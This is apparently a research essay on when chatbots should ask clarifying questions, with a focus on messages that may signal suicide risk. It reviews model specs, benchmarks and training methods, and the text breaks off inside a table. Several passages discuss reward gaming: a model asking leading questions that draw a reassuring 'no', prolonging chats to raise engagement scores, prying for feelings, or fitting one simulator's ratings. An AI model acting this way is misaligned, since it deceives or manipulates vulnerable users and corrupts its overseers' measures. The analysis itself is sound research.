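A relaxed explanation is better evidence that a user is safe than a bare "no", because a suicidal user can easily type "no" to end the subject. A model should accept either answer without cross-examining the user. After a bare "no", it should stay gentle and mention that help is available, since denial is common. VERA-MH can mark guidance to human care as not relevant once a user denies suicidal thoughts, so a model could drop the subject completely without losing credit. If the user later shows a new warning sign, such as giving away possessions, the model has reason to ask again. Without a new sign, asking again would be needless, and VERA-MH penalises needless questions.

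If the user gives an ambivalent answer, the model should follow up without pressing for a yes or no, because the user's own account may contain the most useful information. It should first respond to what the user has said, then ask whether they are thinking of suicide or wishing for a rest from everything, and whether they are having these thoughts now.

A clear "yes" usually raises the risk above 37.5%, the point at which the crisis reply became the best choice, but the model can now adapt that reply to the person. Someone with passing thoughts and no intention of acting on them needs time to talk, and help reaching a professional and a friend. Under VERA-MH, the chatbot should do more when the danger is immediate: stress crisis or emergency services, address whatever stops the user from contacting them, and encourage the user to be with another person and away from any means of suicide.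 If the applicant says they can't face a phone call, the model can look for a text service or draft a message to a friend.

The model should never diagnose the user or discuss methods of suicide. Clinicians found models doing both in some of the VERA-MH conversations. The model should also keep replying after giving a crisis number, because the user may not call straight away.

A user who ignores the question may still be in danger. The model can repeat the question once while agreeing to help with the request, so that the user doesn't have to discuss suicide to get help. If the user ignores it again, the model should stop asking, give the details of a crisis service in one sentence and start on the request, while checking later messages for clearer signs of danger.

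## What developers ask of their models, and how seldom models ask users

Whether a model asks the applicant anything depends largely on its training, and developers publish some of their aims. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies intend their models to behave. But OpenAI admits that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

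### What the rules say about asking

OpenAI has wanted its models to ask clarifying questions since the first Model Spec in May 2024. The summary in *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours, just after assuming the user has the best intentions.

However, asking has been a fairly weak default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of February 2025 by level. Stating assumptions and asking questions was a guideline, which a model may drop if the context seems to call for it. Supporting users in mental health discussions was a user-level rule, which a model may drop only if the user explicitly says so. In the version dated 27 October, OpenAI (2025) tied questions to what could go wrong. The model should work out which of its actions depend on an assumption about the user's goals, and ask as appropriate. OpenAI's example of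 a mistake was an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). By his account, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can, seek clarification as needed, and check with the user if it expects them to regret the request on reflection.

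The new Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it, but it can't treat its prediction as the user's decision.

Anthropic relies more on character and less on rules, a contrast that Mowshowitz thinks has widened. Its January 2026 constitution asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider users' unstated goals. Users can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk. If someone's life is in danger, Claude should point them to emergency services regardless of instructions from the business that deployed it.

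### Where the rules conflict

The applicant's message shows how these rules can conflict. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. A model that takes "lol" at face value and asks for the next job listing falls short of that. But a model that treats the applicant as crushed assumes what they feel without checking. A tentative reflection or a question avoids both problems because it lets the applicant say which reading is right.

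The advice to cover all the possibilities works badly when one of them is suicide, because a user who was joking would learn that they had sounded suicidal.

OpenAI's guidance on context can also conflict with its wish for models to be open about what they are uncertain of. The Spec has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz reports that the model should use this information silently or naturally where possible, which spares users from having their own history awkwardly recited to them. But suppose a model takes the applicant's message seriously because they mentioned sleeping badly a month ago. If the model doesn't say so, the applicant can't explain that a noisy neighbour was the cause. Being open about its uncertainty would mean mentioning the bad sleep.

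Anthropic's rule about professional help has the same gap. If an applicant adds "just venting, no advice please," Claude should hold back unless there are signs of risk, but it is unclear from the message whether "no point trying anymore" is such a sign.

Worked examples could settle some of this by showing a model how to weigh one rule against another. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

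### What OpenAI changed for users in distress

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a user who enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock because they realised, after two sleepless nights, that they are invincible. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might miss the danger or take the message as a joke ("infer play"), and could reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. The company planned an update to GPT-5 that would ground the user in reality instead. It also said that its classifiers, the programs that detect risky content, sometimes underestimated how severe a message was.

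The example complicates the case for asking, because a question can go along with the user's belief, as "What does being invincible feel like?" does. Asking "When did you last sleep?" would help the model find out whether the user is in danger.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reported a broader update covering psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, about half the share who express suicidal intent. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models.

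The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, after an update, the share of ChatGPT's replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence and from 77% to 91% for suicide. The figures don't measure how often ChatGPT asked users questions. A model could follow most of these rules and still never find out whether a user was in danger, a fault that clinicians often found when using VERA-MH.

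OpenAI's test of the whole Model Spec gives no separate figure for clarifying questions. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses, fewer than three per clause. GPT-5 Thinking graded one reply to each conversation. GPT-4o followed the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, but as the grader it may have favoured replies like its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The test also predates the current Spec.

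### Models that call a question ambiguous and answer it anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether models that can recognise ambiguity also act on it. The study used 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, of which people had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models answered the questions in one run and, in a separate run, judged whether each question was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5-nano, then labelled whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

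The paper appeared in May 2026, but the models were old by then. The most recent was GPT-4.1, and the Claude models were from the 3.5 generation. The table shows results for six of the ten models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
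| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |

Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered between 86% and 93%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on about one ambiguous question in twenty.

The models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than the paper's title suggests. Most of them also labeled a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished clear questions from ambiguous ones. The prompt may have encouraged this by listing several reasons why a question might be ambiguous. The few requests for clarification were also poorly targeted. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions, a slightly higher rate than on the ambiguous ones. If a model like that asked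 more often, many of its extra questions would be unnecessary.

The labels are also too noisy for such small percentages to be precise. GPT-5-nano, the judge, found that GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, asked for clarification on 0.3% and never refused. By those labels, at least 99% of its replies should have contained only an answer, but GPT-5-nano put that figure at 91.7%. The true rates of asking could be several points higher, but would still be far below the rates at which most of the models recognised ambiguity.

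A bigger problem is that Su and Cardie told the models to answer the questions directly. The models might have asked users more questions without that instruction. An appendix reports accuracy under a setting named "refuse if ambiguous". If the setting did what its name implies, it had little effect on GPT-4.1, whose accuracy on ambiguous questions was 52% with it and 53% without it.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. GPT-4o also recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions, 62% instead of 80%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that a question can be answered, without checking whether it still has several meanings. Something similar could happen with the applicant, because a long conversation about a cover letter gives a model plenty of material for a reply without settling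 what "trying" means.

### How much the rate depends on the instructions

*ClarifyMT-Bench*, published in December 2025, gives a very different picture of how often models ask. It contains 1,020 ambiguous requests, most of them practical or factual, and six kinds of simulated user who reply to clarifying questions. One kind gives precise information, one refuses to clarify, and the others are vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. Pairing each request with each kind of user makes 6,120 conversations of two or three turns. At each turn, the model must either answer or ask.

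The table shows how often seven of the ten models asked. Asking was right in the first two columns and wrong in the last two, where the user had either supplied the information or declined to give it.

| Model | Asked about the opening request | Asked again after a vague reply | Asked again after a precise reply | Asked again after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 82% | 31% | 59% |
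| o3 | 72% | 73% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 96% | 51% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 95% | 63% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 85% | 30% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 77% | 32% | 51% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87% | 37% | 3% | 27% |

Both studies tested GPT-4.1. It asked for clarification on 0.3% of ambiguous questions when told to answer, and on 78% when the prompt offered a clarifying question as one of two permitted replies. The two sets of questions differ, but surely not by enough to explain the whole gap. Much of what looks like a fixed reluctance to ask therefore depends on the prompt. A user who types "lol ok" gives no such instructions, so neither percentage predicts what a chatbot would do.

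The researchers conclude that models tend to answer too soon. That is true of Qwen-2.5-7B once the user has replied, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly made the opposite mistake, pressing users who had already given a precise answer or refused to give one. Repeating a question about suicide can be justified, but asking again whether the user wants to vent is nagging.

The researchers also report that models do worse as a conversation goes on, but their figures may not show this. For example, o3 was right on 71.8% of first turns, and on 64.2% of second turns in the results broken down by type of user. Multiplying the two gives 46.1%, which is its second-turn score in the results broken down by type of ambiguity. The same multiplication comes within one percentage point of the corresponding score for all ten models. We would expect this if a turn counted as correct only when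 the earlier turns were correct too. If so, o3's reported 41% on third turns means that it asked correctly in roughly 85% of the cases it had got right until then, and the decline comes mostly from the scoring.

Logs of real use avoid the problem of artificial prompts. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbot logs with conversations between people to study *grounding*, the work people do to make sure they understand each other. The language models started a clarification about a third as often as people did, and made follow-up requests about a sixteenth as often. When an early misunderstanding went unrepaired, the conversation was more likely to break down later. However, the human conversations were about tasks such as booking travel, where one person has to ask the other for dates and prices, so people chatting about a rejection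 might ask less.

### Why models answer instead of asking

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, with very different amounts of evidence behind them.

One possible reason models seldom ask questions is that human raters prefer complete answers, so training on their preferences discourages asking. Su and Cardie suggest this, but they didn't train any models to test it. An earlier study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024), tested part of this explanation. It found that training a model on typical preference data reduced how often it clarified, acknowledged or followed up on what the other person had said. This is good evidence that such training can cause the problem, but it doesn't show why the raters chose as they did, and the preference data that companies use today may be different.

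Models may also seldom ask because training rewards each reply separately, before the user's answer to a question can improve a later reply. Under the most lenient of Su and Cardie's rules for scoring factual questions, for example, an answer to an ambiguous question is correct if it fits any of the possible meanings. GPT-4.1 scored 63.5% under that rule, while a reply that only asked which meaning the user meant would score nothing. A model trained to maximise such a score would learn never to ask, however well it recognised ambiguity.

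This reasoning is sound for any reward that works that way, but it is harder to establish how much it explains in real chatbots. Zou and colleagues trained a model for emotional support by crediting earlier decisions for later results. On one set of support conversations, it chose the strategy recorded in the data 65% of the time, compared with 62% for the best of the other methods. The gain is small, and their results don't show how many of the better choices were questions.

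The third explanation is that reasoning leads a model to settle on a single reading. The results from *ClarifyMT-Bench* are mixed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 asked less often than GPT-4.1 when asking was right. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3's base model to reason, asked more often than V3 about opening requests and less often after vague replies. When the researchers told two small models to reason step by step, both asked more after vague replies, but one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, also kept questioning 87% of the users who had just given a precise answer. The comparisons between models can't isolate the effect of reasoning because the models differ in many other ways. The step-by-step test does isolate it, and the results count against the explanation. But that test involved only prompting, and long training in reasoning could have a different effect, as Ni and colleagues'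 results on human disagreement suggest.

Models can ask more appropriately without new training. *ClarifyMT-Bench* introduces ClarifyAgent, a procedure that makes a model list what is missing, guess what kind of user it has, keep track of what the user has settled, and then decide. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 71% to 88%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 58% to 88%. Llama also accepted refusals 82% of the time, up from 44%. But the procedure picks the kind of user from the same six categories that were used to create the test's users. Real people don't fit neatly into those categories, so it would probably help less outside the test.

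### Requests about feelings

Su and Cardie's types of ambiguity include time, place and shared names, but not what a person feels. *ClarifyMT-Bench* includes unclear goals and conflicting wishes, which are slightly closer to feelings. GPT-4.1 graded the models' clarifying questions higher when they were about concrete gaps, such as a missing name, than when they were about unstated preferences or broader intentions. Its grades correlated moderately with people's ratings (0.66). Models may therefore ask both fewer and worse questions when the uncertainty is about a feeling.

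The 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues offers more direct evidence, since some of its conversations came from a collection of emotional support sessions. The researchers had models write the supporter's next turn and compared it with what the human supporter had written. Across the study's collections, the models did less than people to check or show that they had understood, and tended to write as if they already had. Those models are now several generations old. The best evidence on newer models is the clinicians' finding that chatbots often never confirmed whether a user was suicidal, but that finding covers only one kind of question.

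None of these studies reports how often a current chatbot asks what a user feels or wants before it gives advice. A useful count would have to leave out kind but uninformative questions such as "Do you want to talk about it?"

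## Training a model to ask at the right moments

To ask at the right moments, a model has to estimate how likely each reading of a message is and then choose a reply that suits those estimates. Researchers have mostly trained these two skills separately, and the second mainly on factual and practical requests, so the training methods would need changes to work for tone.

### Training the reading

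Developers often train a model to recognise emotion by rewarding it for the label most readers chose, which teaches it to ignore everyone else. Wu and colleagues instead rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for matching the whole label distribution. In their method, SHALA-LLM (June 2026), the model writes a probability for each label and receives

reward = *H* × (1 − *D*)

where *D* is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and the readers' shares, usually defined as the square root of the divergence described earlier. *H* is the entropy of the readers' shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Its purpose is to make the model learn more from texts that divide readers.

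The training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning that several of the methods below share. The model writes several answers to the same text, and the program compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows results on GoEmotions and on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs that 100 people judged.

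| Training | Distance from readers, ChaosNLI | Accuracy, ChaosNLI | Distance from readers, GoEmotions | Accuracy, GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60% | 0.681 | 36% |
| Majority labels | 0.477 | 70% | 0.542 | 60% |
| Label distributions, without *H* | 0.192 | 74% | 0.449 | 61% |
| Label distributions, with *H* | 0.181 | 77% | 0.465 | 60% |

On ChaosNLI, training on majority labels made the model more accurate but moved its probabilities further from the share of readers who chose each label. Training on label distributions improved accuracy and brought the probabilities closer to those shares. On GoEmotions, training on label distributions brought the probabilities closer to the readers' shares than training on majority labels did, with about the same accuracy.

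The weight *H* made much less difference, probably because it usually cancels out of the advantage. Every answer to the same text gets the same *H*, which scales the rewards and their standard deviation equally. Rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 give advantages of −1 and +1, and halving them to 0.3 and 0.4 gives the same advantages. If the researchers used the formula as printed, *H* mattered only for texts on which readers agreed completely or almost completely. When readers agree completely, *H* and all the rewards are zero, so the model learns nothing from those texts, even though a model that judges tone needs them to learn when to be sure.

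Listing several interpretations is also easier than judging how likely each one is. For one pair of sentences, 45% of people said the second followed from the first, 38% said the two contradicted each other, and 17% said neither. The untrained model predicted a contradiction with certainty. The trained model listed several valid interpretations but gave half its probability to "neither".

Even perfect probabilities of this kind would describe how readers interpret a message, and readers often misjudge what the writer meant. The probabilities also don't change the reply by themselves, since models can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still answer it.

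### Judging a question by the replies it makes possible

To counter the bias against questions that comes from judging single replies, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, let the conversation run one exchange further before judging. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a question with several correct answers, such as "Who played Annie?", and create one simulated user for each answer.
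2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Let each simulated user reply to each clarifying question, and have the model answer that user.
4. Score each first reply by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a question and the direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.
5. Train the model on pairs of replies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

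If three users ask about *Annie* and each means a different film (1982, 1999 or 2014), a direct answer about one film satisfies only one of them. The model can satisfy all three by first asking "Which film do you mean?" Asking "Do you mean the film or the comic strip?" doesn't help, because all three would say "the film" and the model would still have to guess which one.

The model asked better questions when its training judged them by the answers they led to. Versions of Llama 3 8B that always asked a question scored 36.5 out of 100 when trained this way, and 30.9 when trained with an ordinary reward model that judged only the first reply. A version that always answered directly scored 24.8. Part of the gain may come from hints, because the simulated users knew the right answer. The researchers discarded user replies that stated it outright, but scores rose even on unambiguous questions,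 where there should be little to clarify.

The model learned much less about when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer asked for clarification on 56% of the questions. Its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% when the same number of clarifying questions were placed at random. It did somewhat better at answering directly when its answer would have been right (62%, compared with 55% for random placement).

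The method would ask far too often in the case of the rejected applicant, because only the tie-break penalizes asking. With one simulated user for each reading, a question that helped the suicidal user would beat the light reply even if that reading had a one in 10,000 chance of being right. The method needs both the probability of each reading and a penalty for asking, as in the earlier calculation of what a question is worth.

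In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) more directly train a model to choose between asking and answering. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training, starts from conversations in which people have labelled each turn as needing a question or an answer. It pairs a reply that makes the correct move with one that makes the wrong move. The model also writes its own reply. If that reply makes the wrong move, it becomes the bad example. If it makes the right move, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the reply counts as good only if the final answer is right.

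This training can work with little data. After training on 50 conversations about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 (macro-F1) for choosing between asking and answering, compared with 0.69 after ordinary training on the same conversations. On a reading-comprehension dataset, it reached only 0.53 with 250 conversations. The method also assumes that the need to clarify is objective, which Chen and colleagues call their biggest limitation. That assumption is less plausible for tone, because a message that seems like an obvious joke to one person can seem like a cry for help to another.

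*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without those labels by simulating the next few turns after each possible reply and rewarding the reply for how the conversation goes. The reward combines task success, a penalty for length and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. In a study with 201 people writing documents, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

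The trained model also asked more needless questions. After training on coding tasks, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous reading-comprehension questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. One participant in the writing study complained that the model asked for information they had already given.

### VagueBench: making clear requests vague

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (November 2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues address both what to ask and when. To build their benchmark, VagueBench, they started with more than 100,000 requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. Filtering left 4,930 complete requests, with an average of 1.4 goals and 4.6 details each.

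The researchers then removed information in two steps. For example, a user asks for a five-bullet summary of an article, focused on its economic implications. The first version replaces "summarize" with "work on" but keeps the details. The second is just "Help me work on this article". Because the researchers know what they removed, they can measure how much of it a model recovers.

A simulated user holds the full request. It reveals a missing fact only when the model asks about it and otherwise gives replies such as "I haven't decided yet". The model can ask for up to ten turns. Its final answer gets a coverage score from 0 to 1, which falls if the answer omits something the user wanted or adds an unsupported assumption.

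Two graduate students thought that at least 96% of the vague requests called for a question. However, they saw each vague request beside the complete one, which makes the missing information more noticeable. For example, many people seeing only "work on this article, five bullet points" would read it as a request for a summary.

### DialogGRPO: a reward for each question

To train a model on these requests, the researchers first build a map of possible conversations. At each point, a stronger model that knows the missing facts proposes several questions, and the simulated user answers them. Each question gets a reward:

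reward = *α* × new facts learned + average value of what follows

The number of new facts has an upper limit. The value of what follows a question is the coverage score of the eventual answer minus a small penalty, *λ*, for each question, averaged over several continuations. A question that reveals nothing gets the average value of the other questions' continuations minus *λ*.

The table works through this for "Help me work on this article". The values are invented, with *α* at 0.1 and *λ* at 0.05.

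| Question | New facts | Value of what follows | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What should I do with it, and in what format?" | 2 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.26 |
| "What should I do with it?" | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| "Is it a long article?" | 0 | 0.575 (after the charge) | 0.575 | −1.19 |

The model then learns to imitate the questions, each weighted by *e*^(advantage / constant). If the constant is 1, the best question here counts about twelve times as much as the useless one. Since the map already exists, training doesn't need a simulated user to reply at every step.

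The table shows how often models asked. The lower five rows all use Qwen3.5-27B.

| Model or method | Goal unclear | Goal and details unclear | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no training | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
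| Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method for planning questions | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Imitation of the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

No untrained model asked about more than 11% of the vague requests. The prompt made Qwen3.5-27B ask much more often, but it asked about complete requests almost as often as vague ones. Training with DialogGRPO taught it to tell the two apart without lowering its scores on six general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

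The low rate on complete requests seems more likely to come from training examples in which nothing was missing and the right move was to answer than from the relative rewards, which Zhang, Bao and colleagues credit. They say these rewards discourage asking when every possible question is of little use. But if all the questions at some point were equally useless, each would have an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1, and the model would still imitate them. The model that imitated the best conversations without relative rewards also asked about only 6.4% of complete requests, probably because it learned from the same kind of examples.

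The answers improved too. When both the goal and the details were unclear, the coverage score rose from 0.38 to 0.67. It also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where there was nothing to find out, so some of the improvement must come from better answering rather than better questions.

The ability transferred only partly to other kinds of ambiguity. The trained Qwen model asked for clarification on about 16% of AmbigQA's ambiguous factual questions and a trained Gemma model on about 34%, up from 1% for both. *CollabLLM* transferred even less well to VagueBench, where it asked for clarification on about 3% to 4% of the vague requests. A model trained to ask about budgets and formats probably won't start asking about feelings unless its training includes examples of that too.

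### A proposal for tone

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest existing training for emotional conversations. The simulated user has a hidden emotional state and hidden thoughts about the problem. It wants comfort when very upset and becomes more open to advice as it calms down. The model earns a reward if the user's feelings and thinking improve over the next one to three turns, with more weight on whichever the user needs more.

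The trained model averaged 79 out of 100 for improving the simulated user's state, compared with 67 for the best rival method. Overall ratings of its replies rose much less, from 2.70 to 2.74 out of 5. Since the same simulator provided both the training reward and the score out of 100, the model may partly have learned to produce replies that this particular simulator rates highly.

The reward also has no term for finding out whether a user is in danger. A cheerful reply could lift a suicidal user's mood for a turn or two and earn a good score. The method gives the user's feelings and thinking equal weight when they move in opposite directions, so that a gain in one won't offset harm to the other, but a large enough gain still does.

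A model that handles ambiguous tone would need different data and a different reward. This design is a proposal that nobody has tested.

To collect messages labeled by their own writers, a company could ask consenting users, soon after they send a message, whether they were joking, how they felt and what kind of reply they wanted. This need not be expensive. Li and colleagues paid writers $2.50 each to submit and label their posts, or about 42 cents per usable post, while labels from six readers cost $1.20 to $2.40 per post. The model would assign a probability to each possible interpretation of a message, and a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score would compare those probabilities with the writer's answer.

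Few people will volunteer messages they wrote while suicidal, so clinicians would have to write some of these cases. The training set would then contain a larger share of them than real conversations do. If 30% of its ambiguous messages came from suicidal users and the true share was 2%, a model trained on it would start with odds of danger 21 times too high. Developers would have to give those messages less weight when training the model to estimate risk. The set would also need many messages with an obvious tone, to teach the model when a question is unnecessary.

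The proposed training would treat tentative reflection as its own choice, separate from asking and answering. If "ask" and "answer" are the only choices, a reflection will probably count as an answer, and the model will learn to avoid it whenever the label is "ask". Chen and colleagues note that their method can handle more than two kinds of move, and Zou and colleagues treat clarifying questions and empathetic statements as separate strategies in emotional support. The training would also separate a question about what the user wants from a question about suicide.

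With unequal penalties, the reward would be the negative of the expected loss in the earlier table. It would be higher for the reflection at a 2% risk and for the direct question at a 10% risk.

An ordinary GRPO setup could lose this distinction. Suppose it tests each reply on eight simulated users drawn at random, and 2% of such users are suicidal. In 85% of the groups, none of the eight will be suicidal, and the light reply will score slightly better on average than the reflection. When a suicidal user does appear, the light reply will score very badly, but dividing by the standard deviation shrinks that result to the same scale as a minor annoyance. The training should therefore simulate every kind of user for every reply and weight each loss by the probability of that kind of user before comparing the replies.

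**Simulated users who deny, deflect or do not know.** The simulated user in VagueBench reveals a fact whenever the model asks about it. The table lists some less cooperative simulated users for the applicant's message.

| What is true of the user | Reply to a reflection | Reply to a question about suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Was joking | "nah im fine" | "omg no" |
| Is hurt and says so | "yeah. third one this month" | "no, just gutted" |
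| Is suicidal and denies it | "yeah it stung a bit" | "no lol" |
| Is suicidal and changes the subject | "anyway heres the next one" | "can you just do the letter" |
| Is hurt but hasn't noticed | "huh. maybe it did" | "dont think so?" |

The reward should depend on the user's actual state, even when the user conceals it. If it depended on what the user said, the model could earn a high reward by asking "You're not thinking of anything silly, are you?", which tends to get a reassuring "no".

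The last row is hard to score because, as Holter and colleagues point out, subjective meanings have no correct answer to check a clarification against. When a user doesn't know what they feel, the training could check whether they still accept the description a few turns later, rather than reward the model for finding their "true" feeling.

DialogGRPO's map of conversations would also need to change, because it treats two conversations as the same once they have revealed the same facts. According to *MICA* (2026), a user's state in an emotional conversation depends on what the model has already said. A user who mentioned suicidal thoughts after a gentle reflection may be willing to say more, while one who admitted them after three blunt questions may be about to leave. The training would have to treat those conversations as different.

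### How the training could go wrong

The trained model might ask out of habit, even when a message is clear. Asking about even 5% of clear messages can produce many needless questions, because most messages to a chatbot have no worrying ambiguity in their tone. Suppose 5% of messages are ambiguous in this way, and the model asks about 91% of those and 5% of the rest, close to DialogGRPO's rates. Out of 1,000 messages, it would ask about 46 ambiguous ones and 48 clear ones, so about half its questions would be needless. This is less of a problem for practical requests, because more than half of those that Zhang, Bao and colleagues sampled lacked important information.

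The reward for new facts could make this worse because it encourages the model to pack several questions into one. That may be efficient for choosing a restaurant, but it would feel like a questionnaire to someone who has just been rejected. Zou and colleagues define a clarification as a single brief question, partly to keep the tone gentle.

A model could also learn to ask questions that keep people talking. The reward in *CollabLLM* includes a rating for engagement, and asking a question is an easy way to raise it. The length penalty helps somewhat, but it is capped, so once a conversation reaches the cap, the model can prolong it without further penalty. This might waste a few minutes in a document editor, but a lonely user could spend the evening answering questions about their mood that never lead to better help or contact with another person.

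Zhang, Bao and colleagues warn that a company could steer this kind of training towards collecting personal information the task doesn't need. They say their reward limits the danger by crediting only facts that the final answer requires. They also recommend that companies restrict what a model may ask for, audit sensitive questions and let users decline. This limit is harder to set for feelings. A reward for every feeling disclosed would teach the model to pry. The proposed reward credits a user's answer only if it leads to a better reply, so learning why the applicant's last relationship ended would earn no credit. Engagement scores shouldn't count towards the reward either.

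Simulated users may also be more forthcoming than people, even if some are told to deny or deflect. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers of an airline or a shop. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information early, showed too little real uncertainty, and rated the assistant more favourably than people did. On a scale of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76, while people compared with one another scored 93. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap in a study of 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks.

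Such a gap would be dangerous for the applicant. If simulated suicidal users always admitted their thoughts when asked, the model would learn that a "no" means no danger, and would go back to joking. Real suicidal users may deny these thoughts, and the earlier example of denial showed that the risk after a "no" can still be too high for a joke.

Simulated users can be more useful for training assistants when they have learned from real people's messages. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical assistants against different simulated users and had 283 people compare them. When the simulator was an ordinary model playing a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages,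 they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. In separate automatic tests, using a larger model to play the user didn't help, but using a larger simulator trained on real messages did.

That evidence conflicts somewhat with the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, in which UserLM-8B, another simulator trained on real users' messages, scored 62 for resemblance to people, below GPT-5.1's 74. The tasks and models differed, and a simulator may be useful for training even if it scores poorly on resemblance. Neither study involved users who were hiding distress. Real messages may not include enough examples of hidden distress either, because a conversation in which someone successfully hid how they felt looks like any other unless they later say so.

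## Testing whether a model handles ambiguous tone well

A developer could test a model by showing it messages from people who have explained what they felt, then counting how often it names the right feeling. That would measure how well the model reads tone but not how well it replies, so a model can score higher while treating its users worse.

### Why accuracy is the wrong score

Suppose 1,000 people send the applicant's message, of whom 795 are joking, 200 are in a low mood and 5 have suicidal thoughts. A model that takes every message as a joke is right 79.5% of the time. With the losses used earlier, its light replies have an average loss of (795 × 0 + 200 × 4 + 5 × 100) ÷ 1,000 = 1.30.

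The table compares that policy with four others. Under the last two, the model asks about suicide in reply to the same 20 messages, 4 from people at risk and 16 from people who were joking.

| Policy | Average loss | People at risk not asked | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reply lightly | 1.300 | 5 | 0 |
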